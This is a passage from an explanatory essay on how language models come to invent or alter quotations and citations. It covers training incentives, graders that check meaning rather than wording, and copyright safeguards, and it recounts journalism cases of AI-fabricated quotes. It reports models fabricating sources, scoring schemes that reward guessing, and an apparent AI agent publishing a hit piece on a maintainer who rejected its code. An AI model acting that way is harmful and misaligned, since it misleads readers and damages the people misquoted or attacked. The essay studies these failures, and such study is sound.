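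Asking for citations might lead to more mistakes simply by making answers longer, so Naboulsi also asked for longer answers without mentioning citations. The citation request still had a larger effect, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the preregistered one. The study tested open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, which are well short of the strongest systems available.

Naboulsi concedes that instruction-following could explain the result. That is a serious problem for a theory about training rewards, but it matters less here, because a model that supplies a reference when asked, whether or not it has one, would presumably do the same with a quotation. In AttriBench, GPT-5.1 named authors more readily when asked outright, which is consistent with this. Training that scores a lucky guess higher than admitting ignorance would strengthen the habit.

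A user can also suggest the wrong speaker. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether stored information about users distorts a model's answers, includes the popular line about insanity and "doing the same thing over and over again". The stored information showed that the user liked to credit the line to Albert Einstein. The model opened with the Einstein attribution, then added that the origin is debated. By the benchmark's standard, it should have begun with the lack of consensus. This is one mild example, since people do commonly credit Einstein.

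### The meaning arrives without the words

Retrieval should remove the need for recall when the model receives the full page, but the software around the model may supply only a search snippet, a summary or, if a news site blocks AI companies, an error message. If the user has asked for key quotations and the page is missing, the model works from memory, and the headline helps it make more convincing guesses.

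Summaries also lose information, but less visibly. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested two tools, mem0 and LangMem, that condense conversations into notes for a model to use later. The test included five ways of telling the system that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. One speaker wrote that she "got bumped up to admin yesterday", another that she had been "elevated this morning", and a third mentioned it in passing after complaining about the coffee machine. Both tools turned all five into a confident, dated record that Alice was an administrator.

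The notes might be good enough for someone who only needs to know Alice's job. But a model asked to quote the speaker could not recover the exact word from them, whether it was "bumped", "promoted" or "elevated". It would have to abstain or choose one. A more capable model would not help, because the notes no longer contain the original word.

Quotations altered by this cause should keep the original meaning but change most of the words. Perplexity's version of Sharon Graham's remark fits that pattern, and so does the Ars Technica error as the reporter described it. The wording alone doesn't prove the cause, though, because a model with the full article in its input can also replace words with synonyms.

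### Do copyright safeguards change the wording?

Developers have a legal reason to stop models from reproducing long passages of copyrighted text, and some ways of doing this could plausibly alter accurate quotations. The clearest case is a filter described in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025), which finds long word-for-word matches with protected text in a model's output and rewrites them. If the filter rewrote an accurate quotation but left the quotation marks in place, the result would be a false quotation. The filter allows matches below a chosen length, so it might not change a typical one-sentence quotation.

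Training can have a similar effect. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) collected 16,000 passages that a model could largely recite, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. To test whether it could still quote on request, they asked for poems and for the opening words of out-of-copyright books. The success rate fell from 28.0% to 5.5% for one small model, Tulu3-8B, and from 26.5% to 1.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Instructing Tulu3-8B to write completely original text, without the extra training, lowered its rate to 17.3%.

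These results show that discouraging copying can make models worse at quoting, but not what the models produced instead. An answer counted as a success if its first 50 words overlapped with the original by more than half, so some successes may have been inexact. A failure could have been a loose paraphrase, an invented passage or a refusal, and only the first two would mislead readers if presented in quotation marks.

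The damage also seems avoidable. Chen and colleagues trained another version with a switch that allowed or discouraged copying, and it still succeeded 27.5% of the time when copying was allowed. The ordinary later training that turned Llama 3.1 8B into Tulu3-8B had already cut recitation of book passages from 16.0% to 1.2% without reducing the model's ability to quote on request.

A more drastic approach is to prevent memorisation. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an openly released model, excluded selected tokens from the training objective so that the model would not learn long exact sequences. The model's overlap with test passages from books stayed at baseline however often those passages had appeared in training. Such a model could presumably recall few quotations exactly, so it would need to look quotations up or decline to give them.

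No published study appears to have compared a commercial chatbot's quotations with and without its copyright safeguards, so there is no direct evidence that these safeguards cause misquotation in practice. The safeguards could not explain the Bender quotation, because there was no original sentence to protect.

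## Why might factuality training leave false quotations in place?

Factuality training, which teaches models to state fewer falsehoods, should make false quotations rarer, but they may decline more slowly than other errors because the usual tests check whether a claim is true and rarely whether a speaker used those exact words. This is only a hypothesis, since no published experiment appears to count a model's invented quotations before and after such training. The evidence comes from how the tests work and from similar tasks, such as giving scholarly references.

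### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none. The argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has finished only the first training stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

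The reasoning builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. If many items in a sample have turned up only once, there are probably many others that have not turned up at all. A model that imitates its training text will often give a date for one of these missing birthdays, since dates usually follow such questions, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

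error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things occur in the training text. It should be small after the first stage.

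Quotations fit this argument fairly well. Newspapers print most remarks only once or a few times, and you can't work out a speaker's exact words from her opinion. E is also enormous, because a thought can be phrased in so many ways. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, though, since it assumes that correct answers are random and that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training text.

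Repetition may not be enough either. In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models often invent book and article references, even though real ones usually appear in many places. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. The same could be true of widely reprinted quotations.

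This lower limit on errors applies only to the first training stage. A model can make fewer errors by answering "I don't know" more often than such answers appear in its training text, and later training could teach it to do so.

### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so guessing improves a model's expected score even when it has only a 1% chance of being right. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

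Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it needs to be and penalising errors to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t) points, where t is the required confidence. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) = (p−t)/(1−t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2, and the 2026 version gives 3.) A model with 40% confidence in its answer has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, so it should abstain. With no penalty, its expected score would be 0.4 points, so it should guess.

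For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring affects a simple safeguard. A model answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the instructions stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models' scores also rose.

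Stating the penalty did not eliminate overconfidence. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

Asking a model the same question twice might work unusually well for detecting invented quotations, because two invented versions of a remark should rarely have the same wording. But the model would need to compare the exact words. If it compared only the meaning, it would count two different invented quotations in which Emily Bender worries about bias as agreement, and it would print the first.

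### Graders that check the meaning

An error penalty discourages false quotations only if the grader marks them as errors. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting a speaker's opinion right but only a 5% chance of producing her exact words, and the threshold is again 0.75. If the grader checks the wording, the expected score for supplying a quotation is 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8 points, so the model should abstain. If the grader checks only the opinion, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should supply the quotation even though the wording is probably invented.

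Many automatic graders check something close to the opinion. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used method of scoring long answers. They asked chatbots for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each ("atomic facts"), and checked every statement against Wikipedia. The score is the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% and Perplexity 71%.

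The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for birthplaces and jobs but less so for quotations. A false quotation might be one of forty facts in a biography, so the score would barely change even if the checker caught it.

The checker may miss a false quotation because splitting the text into separate facts can remove the wording. *TriQua* (2026) instructs the model to treat the existence of a reported opinion as the fact. In its example, "Critics described the movie as thrilling" becomes "Critics expressed a positive view". If the software handled a direct quotation the same way, an invented sentence would pass whenever the speaker held that view.

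Other systems keep more of the wording. The prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) includes instructions to avoid paraphrasing where possible and use the original text's language. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that FActScore results depend on how the text is split, and that every splitting method it tested missed some claims. The basic approach is still in use, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version with the same two steps of splitting and checking.

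Even if a quotation's exact wording survives when an answer is split into claims, a checker is unlikely to find proof that nobody said it. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had people compare 320 claims from model answers with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left about 42% undecided. Song and colleagues therefore grouped contradicted and undecided claims together as "unsupported". That rule would catch most invented quotations that reached the checker, but it would also penalise a real remark from a local radio interview that Google did not find. Their extractor also ignores subjective opinions, so it might skip some quotations.

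An invented quotation can raise an answer's score on some measures. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which proposes a way to make long answers better calibrated, uses VeriScore as its main measure. VeriScore combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with recall, the number of supported claims relative to a target (capped at 1). If an answer has ten claims, eight of them supported, and the target is ten, precision and recall are both 0.8, and so is the combined score. If the answer also includes an invented quotation that the splitter reduces to one true claim about the speaker's opinion, precision rises to 9/11 and recall to 0.9, for a combined score of about 0.86.

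These measures can also shape training. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which Tian and colleagues used automatic factuality measures and the model's own confidence to decide which answers it should learn to prefer. If those measures ignore wording, such training does little to stop a model from inventing quotations that match the person's real opinion.

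### One invented quotation, four checks

The earlier example of the engineer Ruth Pell can show how the checks differ. Suppose the council published a full transcript of the 2019 meeting, in which Pell urges it to repair the spillway without delay. A chatbot then writes that Pell urged the council to act, and it attributes to her a sentence she never said: "Every winter you wait, you are gambling with the whole valley."

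| Check | What the check examines | Does it catch the invention? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim splitting | Whether the transcript supports "Pell urged the council to repair the spillway without delay" | No, unless the software keeps the quoted sentence as a separate claim |
| Short-answer grading | Whether the model answers "the spillway" when asked what Pell wanted repaired | No, because the question does not ask for her words |
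| Preference rating | Which of two answers a person prefers | Probably not, unless the person reads the transcript |
| Exact match | Whether the quoted words appear in the transcript | Yes |

Short-answer tests rarely require exact wording, though they could. A typical SimpleQA question is about which years a Mexican politician was vice president. A model could learn to answer or decline thousands of such questions correctly without ever having to determine whether it can reproduce a sentence word for word.

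The result for preference rating is the least certain. A rater might well prefer the line about gambling with the valley to a plain statement that Pell wanted repairs, especially if checking it meant reading a long transcript. The nearest evidence comes from Naboulsi, who built an artificial judge that was given only surface features of citations, such as how many an answer contained, and not whether the sources existed. It preferred the answers of a fully trained model to those of its base version 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. But the judge was a program that Naboulsi had trained on answers from base and further-trained models. The result shows that a judge that doesn't check sources could reward invented ones, but not that human raters do.

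Naboulsi's other results suggest that rater preferences are not the main cause. Most of the rise in fabricated citations had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers before it trains on preferences between answers. Models may therefore learn early that good answers include sources, and imitate the form of citations without knowing the content.

Exact match works in Pell's case because the transcript is complete. With an incomplete transcript, a failed match could mean either that the chatbot invented the sentence or that nobody recorded it. Unless the software also checked the speaker, exact match would approve a quotation that attributed Pell's real words to the mayor.

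### Why better training may still help

Factuality training may still reduce false quotations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. A model that learns to abstain on questions about birthdays may well become more cautious about quotations, even if no training question mentions one.

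Researchers can directly train a model to prefer answering when it has the relevant knowledge and abstaining when it does not, as in an approach by Yang and colleagues that Zhang, Marone and colleagues describe. There is some reason to expect this training to generalize, since adjusting a single familiarity signal in Brzezinka's work affected abstention across many different names.

Giving models permission to abstain can have a large effect. When Naboulsi told models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers containing any citation fell from 68% to 32%, though some of the missing citations would have been real. Newer models have also fabricated less. Naboulsi cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of factuality training from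 that of a larger model with a better memory.

It is unclear how far a model's caution about facts carries over to sources. Naboulsi trained a simple detector on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model as it processed 4,026 true and false statements. The detector scored 0.947 at telling true statements from false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the model's own citations it scored 0.434, no better than chance. A detector trained on citations scored 0.886 on new ones.

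So the model's internal activity contained information about which citations were fake, but a detector of general falsehood could not find it. Factuality training might miss invented sources for the same reason, although detecting errors and training against them are different tasks. Training that includes citations or quotations would be able to use this information. The result comes from one small, compressed model, and Naboulsi cautions that it does not show that the model knows a citation is fake.

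Developers could also reward exact copying. Zhang, Marone and colleagues generated several answers to each question, measured what share of the 25-character stretches in each answer appeared in Wikipedia, and trained the model to produce answers with more overlap. For a small Llama 2 chat model, the overlap rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, rose from 46.6% to 51.5%.

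A method that rewards models for producing text that matches Wikipedia shows that exact wording can serve as a training signal without much loss elsewhere. But it rewards matching text whether or not it is in quotation marks, and does not check who said it. A model could join real fragments into a sentence that nobody wrote and still score well.

Routine web search probably helps more than any of these methods when the quotation is online, because the model no longer has to remember it. It helps less when a user asks for a remark the person never made. The search then finds no match, and Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to produce a confident answer.

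Better training and search will probably reduce false quotations, mostly by making models decline more often or look up the words. Invented quotations that express a person's real opinion are the most likely to survive, since many graders would count them as correct.

### What experiments have measured

*ParaPO* comes closest to measuring quotation before and after training. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's average score for knowledge and reasoning rose steadily during ordinary post-training, but its ability to recite texts on request hardly changed.

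| Stage | Knowledge and reasoning | Successful recitation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.8 | 26.5% |
| After training on example answers | 67.4 | 30.0% |
| After all later training | 73.9 | 28.0% |

A model can also lose its ability to recite text while keeping most of its knowledge. The paraphrase training nearly eliminated the base model's recitation but lowered its score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, only from 64.0 to 61.2. A developer tracking only the MMLU score would hardly have noticed the loss. But none of these figures measure how often models invent quotations, since a failed recitation could also be a refusal.

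Naboulsi counted fabricated citations, rather than quotations, before and after later training. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions. With three more models included, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. Much of the rise occurred because base models seldom cite anything. In one family, only 5% of the base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% of the final model's. The later training was also general, aimed at making models follow instructions and give answers people like, so the result is only weak evidence about training designed specifically for factuality.

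The authenticity score in *QUILL* would be a suitable measure for quotations, but Xiao and colleagues used it to compare different models, so they could not isolate the effect of training. Nobody seems to have used such a measure on the same model before and after factuality training.

That experiment would need requests for both famous lines and remarks that people never made. It would also need to count exact, altered and invented quotations separately from refusals. Otherwise, a model that had learned to decline every request would look the same as one that had learned to decline only when it couldn't quote accurately.

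## How do invented quotations reach readers?

In most of the well-documented cases, a writer used a chatbot to summarise, organise or edit material and then published some of its output as a quotation. Nobody checked the wording against the original, even when the original was a public web page or a published book. Automated news sites may have nobody to check. Deliberate forgers are harder to stop because they can also invent the speaker and then confirm the quotation in that person's name.

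### Ars Technica: a paraphrase in the notes

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent. A post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website, and Shambaugh described the episode on his blog. On 13 February Ars Technica published an article about the episode that presented words Shambaugh had never written as quotations from his blog.

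Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, explained the error in a statement that *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes at length. He was ill and had tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to copy passages word for word from the blog into his outline. The tool refused to process the post, apparently because it described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and at some point in that exchange he got a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words that he mistook for direct quotations.

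He did not check the quotations in his notes against the blog before putting them in his draft. His co-author, Kyle Orland, relied on him to supply accurate quotations, according to the part of the statement that Aftermath published. Nobody else caught the mistake before publication, although anyone could have searched the blog for the sentences.

Shambaugh noticed the false quotations himself and wrote in a follow-up post that Ars Technica had not contacted him. One had him warning that AI agents can "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations because his blog blocks AI tools from reading it. Edwards contradicts this, saying he pasted the text in. Edwards was in a better position to know, but he also had a reason to present the error as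 a slip.

The false quotation was probably close to Shambaugh's opinion. In the same follow-up post, he expressed the same idea much more bluntly, worrying about "targeted harassment, personal information gathering, and blackmail at scale". The model may have paraphrased him, but a model that knew only the topic might have guessed his opinion.

Ars Technica removed the article the same day, 404 Media reported. Two days later, it admitted the fabrication in an *Editor's Note* (2026) and said that a review of recent work had found no other cases. Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month.

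### Vandermeersch: summaries turned into speech

Peter Vandermeersch had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish branch of its owner, Mediahuis. In late 2025 he became the group's fellow in "Journalism and Society" and wrote a Substack newsletter, much of it about maintaining journalistic standards in the age of AI. He used ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool to summarise long reports, and wrote from the summaries.

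One of those reports was an issue of Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) on the future of journalism. Vandermeersch quoted eight people from it, including Emily Bell, director of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. His newsletter quoted her as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". When NRC asked whether she had said this, Bell replied that she hoped not, because it made her sound like an idiot, according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026).

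Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, became suspicious of the write-up and contacted CJR in early March 2026. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), Bell reports that none of the eight people's quotations came from the issue, and that van den Bos could not find them anywhere else. She spent some time searching for hers, in case she had said it and forgotten. In all, van den Bos found false or unverifiable quotations in 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements.

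NRC published the findings on 19 March, and Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch that evening. Mediahuis's chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, said that the group had strict rules on AI and that Vandermeersch had not followed them, according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. NRC deserves credit for investigating its own former editor, who still worked for its owner.

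It is still unclear who put the quotation marks around the words. The Irish Times asked whether the AI tools had presented invented sentences as direct speech or Vandermeersch had turned their summaries into quotations himself. Turning a summary into a quotation would be worse, because it breaks a basic rule of journalism even if the summary is accurate. His apology suggests that he did this in at least some cases. He wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and that some of them reflected his own interpretation. Bell objected that there was nothing to paraphrase, because she had said nothing of the kind.

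The Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph had reprinted some of the posts. Their editors had worked under Vandermeersch until a few months earlier, which may have made them less inclined to question his copy. By his own account, he discovered late in 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations. He did not correct them, and readers did not hear about the problem until months later. The newspapers took the articles down only after the NRC story.

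### Rosenbaum: 26 errors after five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe, came out in May 2026 from an imprint of BenBella Books, with a foreword by the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Five days later, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days after that, the newspaper ran a front-page story about false quotations in the book.

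The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections its journalists had reviewed. They include several of the types of error defined earlier:

- The technology journalist Kara Swisher had never said the words attributed to her, which compared a language model to a mirror.
- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found two quotations that Rosenbaum had credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made*. They were not in the book, and she said they were also wrong about the science.
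- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, really had said the words quoted, but in a 2023 radio interview and not in the book that Rosenbaum cited.
- The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first half of a quotation but not the second. The ideas agreed with his work, he said, and would have been acceptable without the quotation marks.

Rosenbaum had disclosed in the acknowledgments that he used AI, and he told the newspaper that the tools were ChatGPT and Claude. In his later essay, he said he had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. The early errors, such as broken links or quotations without a source, were easy to spot, but the errors that survived read well and looked complete.

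He also said that AI "fixed" some quotations during the 15 months of editing. If so, a quotation could have been accurate when first checked but false by the time the book went to print. McIntyre's half-real quotation fits this explanation, but nobody has published the drafts that could confirm it.

The book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and editors and proofreaders challenged citations. In *Steven Rosenbaum*, the podcaster Harbinger (2026) reports that some 30 people worked on it. (Harbinger puts the number of false quotations at about 20, compared with the 26 faulty ones in Rosenbaum's essay.) This much editing is weak evidence of careful checking, because an editor can improve a sentence, or ask whether a paragraph belongs in the chapter, without looking up what Barrett wrote.

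After the story appeared, organisers cancelled events and a podcast dropped an interview it had already recorded. Rosenbaum paid for a page-by-page review and published a revised edition. He replaced the Swisher quotation in that edition and texted her to confirm the new one.

### Sites that keep quoting people who do not exist

Ars Technica and Rosenbaum both had reputations to lose and corrected their errors. Many automated sites have little reputation to protect, and complaints may not change what they publish.

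In October 2025 the Tow Center set up an AI agent to sort through Google Alerts and report when news sites cited its research. Within a week, according to Columbia Journalism Review, the agent was flagging unfamiliar sites that quoted "Dr. Emily Bell" on the launch of Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. Bell has no doctorate and had not said what the sites quoted. One of these sites, Berawang News, credited its article to John M. Anderson and listed his past employers. The real Anderson had worked for those employers but had no connection with the site.

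The other sites that published false quotations from Dr. Bell included Indian Defense Review, which was once a peer-reviewed journal on the Indian military and now publishes articles on topics such as Atlantis and window cleaning. The Tow Center had no reason to think that any of the sites drew many readers. But a few months later Vandermeersch, whose articles appeared in national newspapers, misquoted Bell again.

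The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has had less success getting corrections. In 2025 it found false quotations attributed to Eva Galperin, its director of cybersecurity, on three sites. WinBuzzer's version used the phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card", which also appeared in the site's false quotation from Corynne McSherry. The repetition suggests that the AI tool was producing what an EFF lawyer or expert might typically say, with little regard for which person it was quoting.

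WinBuzzer's founder told EFF that he edited every article by hand and had already noticed his tools inventing quotations about EFF in particular, but he still missed them at least twice. WebProNews did not reply when EFF asked for comment about a false Galperin quotation, and in September it published another, attributed to McSherry and supposedly taken from an article in The Verge that does not seem to exist.

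News-USA Today, which describes its reporting as "grounded in verifiable sources and public documents", invented five EFF experts in two months. EFF tried to reach the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. After that, according to a post in Techdirt's *Hallucinations* archive, the site published an article on 9 June 2026 quoting a nonexistent "Jared Cohen" as EFF's executive director, although the real director's name is easy to find with a web search.

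Most of these sites have made no admission like WinBuzzer's, so the use of AI is inferred from the style and volume of their articles. EFF acknowledges that human sloppiness could explain some of them.

### What a list of scandals can show

The trade publication Press Gazette keeps a list of cases in which AI use in journalism went wrong. In October 2026 it had 33 entries, about ten of which involved false or doubtful quotations. The rest included invented bylines, chatbot replies left in articles and a manipulated picture.

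False quotations reach print by several routes. In spring 2026, for example, The New York Times printed an AI summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation. In it, he called politicians who switch parties "turncoats", a word he had not used in the speech. The newspaper corrected the article more than two weeks later, replacing the quotation with a passage from a different speech.

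A journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article. Tobitt reports that the tool never received the article and produced made-up results. The newspaper removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. In Scotland, the Journal of the Law Society withdrew an article by a freelance writer, Victoria Goldiee, because its editor believed the quotations were probably fabricated. An editor in Toronto had suspected Goldiee of using AI and contacted people quoted in her earlier work, who said they had never spoken to her.

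None of this shows how often AI-assisted articles contain false quotations because, as with court filings, nobody has counted the articles without them. The entries are also a selection, which Tobitt describes as the main cases, and he asks readers to email any that are missing. A false quotation in a famous newspaper is therefore far more likely to be included than one in a local paper or a trade newsletter.

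The Press Gazette list also cannot show a trend. It has two entries for 2023, none for 2024, ten for 2025 and 21 for the first ten months of 2026. But the Biharprabha article appeared in 2024, and that same year a reporter at the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, filed at least seven stories with AI-generated quotations attributed to six people. The increase in 2026 may be real, since more journalists now use AI. It may also be partly because Press Gazette started the list recently and more people are looking for cases.

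The biggest gap in the evidence is false quotations that nobody has noticed. Shambaugh found false quotations by reading the article about himself, and the Tow Center found them through alerts it had set up. A bland, flattering false quotation published somewhere obscure could stay online indefinitely without anyone objecting.

### Deliberate forgery

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts originating in Iran whose operators had placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets since July 2025. The articles appeared under seven invented names and were mostly about the Middle East and the conflict between the US and Iran. The operators wrote their prompts in Persian and used ChatGPT to refine long articles in English. OpenAI thought they were probably running a campaign for hire but could not identify them.

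The Port St. Joe Star, a Florida weekly, received an article supposedly by Ervin Hoskins in an email from a small think tank that regularly sends it columns. The publisher did not check who Hoskins was, because he already knew the think tank. Both the column and the author's photograph appear to be AI-generated.

A second persona, "Daniel Robson", appeared more than two dozen times in Canadian outlets. The articles tended to defend the Moroccan state and attack its critics. Nobody has publicly established who was behind Robson, so the evidence that this was propaganda is the content of the articles and the false identity.

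The reports on the two campaigns don't mention forged quotations from real people. The operators invented the speakers instead, which may be safer for a propagandist because no real person can deny the quotation. Companies that want links from news sites have used the same method. Press Gazette found invented experts promoting firms that sold vapes, CBD oil and essay-writing services, often by answering journalists' requests for comment so quickly that AI had probably written the replies. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", an invented art therapist, appeared in the press more than 30 times.

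Deliberate forgeries are harder to detect by checking than accidental ones. Anyone who opened Shambaugh's blog would have seen that Edwards's quotations were false. But a journalist who emails an invented expert about a quotation will get a prompt, friendly reply from the forger confirming it. Robson accepted extensive edits from one magazine over nearly a month, and its editor said this cooperation was reassuring.

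That editor also described a "trust cascade", in which earlier publication serves as a credential for the next outlet. The magazine accepted Robson's pitch because Robson had already written for other Canadian publications, and its own article could then reassure another editor. The scheme ended when editors asked to speak to Robson by video or in person. Robson refused a video call with a Turkish newspaper. When the Ottawa Citizen wanted to meet in person, Robson cited dental surgery and a family visit to France, then broke off contact.

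### Which checks would have worked

For the accidents, somebody had only to open the cited source and search for the exact words.

| Case | Where the false words came from | A check that would have caught them |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | A ChatGPT paraphrase in the reporter's notes | Searching Shambaugh's blog post |
| Vandermeersch | AI summaries of reports | Searching the cited report, or asking Bell |
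| Rosenbaum, quoting Barrett | AI used in research or editing | Searching Barrett's book |
| Rosenbaum, quoting Broussard | Real words with the wrong source | Searching the cited book |
| The New York Times, quoting Poilievre | An AI summary formatted as a quotation | Reading or listening to the speech |
| Berlingske | A tool that lacked the article it was meant to summarise | Opening the earlier article |
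| Invented experts | Emails from whoever runs the persona | Meeting the expert, or calling an employer through a number found independently |

The traditional alternative is to call the speaker, which would have exposed the Swisher and Bell quotations at once. Calling is less reliable for small errors. Broussard could have truthfully confirmed the words and left the wrong source uncorrected, and McIntyre could say only that, to his knowledge, he had never used the phrase. A busy person may well approve a plausible sentence that matches their views, so the original is better evidence where one exists. If there is no original, as with an unrecorded interview, the only evidence is the writer's notes and the speaker's memory.

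These errors occurred despite newsroom rules. Mediahuis already required direct quotations to represent the words actually spoken, Ars Technica had a written AI policy, and Berlingske required a journalist to process whatever an AI tool produced. Each organisation relied on the person using the tool to follow the rule. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) has a similar weakness. It allows AI to summarise articles, makes journalists responsible for what they publish, and promises that they will "strive to verify" AI material, but it does not specify who should compare a quotation with its source.

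Ars Technica has since adopted a stricter rule that bars reporters from using AI to generate, extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. Under this rule, Edwards could not have used the Claude-based tool even as he intended, which was to extract quotations. The rule would also have ruled out Vandermeersch's whole way of working. However, reporters lose a convenience, and an editor who sees only the finished draft can't easily tell whether someone has broken the rule.

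A second person could check quotations more reliably if writers had to attach a source to each one, whether a link, a page number or a recording. The check should come after the last edit, given what Rosenbaum says happened to his quotations, and it should cover every quotation. His book has more than 400 citations. If it had 400 quotations and 26 were faulty, an editor who looked up ten at random would have about an even chance of finding no errors. Looking up all 400 at five minutes each would take about 33 hours, which is a lot for a newspaper but not for a book that took four years. Software can do part of this work when the source text is available.

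Someone also has to be responsible for checking quotations. After the Wyoming case, the newspaper's editor wrote that it did not matter that a hurried new reporter had trusted AI, because catching the false quotations "was my job" (Fortune, 2024). A newsletter like Vandermeersch's may have no editor, so the first chance for a second person to check the quotations probably came at the newspapers that reprinted it.

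These cases are all failures, so they give little evidence of how often editors catch false quotations before publication. Rosenbaum says his team caught many of the obvious ones. The quotation that started the Times investigation was attributed to an anonymous researcher, so nobody outside the project could call the speaker or search for the original. Only the author could produce a record of the conversation, and an editor could have asked to see it before the book went to print.

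## What happens when invented words enter court filings and official records?

A false quotation in an official record can do lasting damage, because later readers treat the record as proof of what someone said. A judge may rely on a brief's account of an earlier ruling, and a doctor may rely on a colleague's note of what a patient said. Courts have caught many invented quotations attributed to judges, whose published opinions anyone can look up. Invented words in a transcript or witness statement are harder to catch, because often the only way to check them is against a recording that few people hear.

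### Quotations that no judge wrote

Lawyers quote earlier rulings in their briefs (written arguments) because courts often have to follow those rulings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal heard the case of Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent who had sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over pay and other matters and lost without a trial. Her lawyer's opening brief contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, and 21 of them were fabricated, as were many more in his reply brief.

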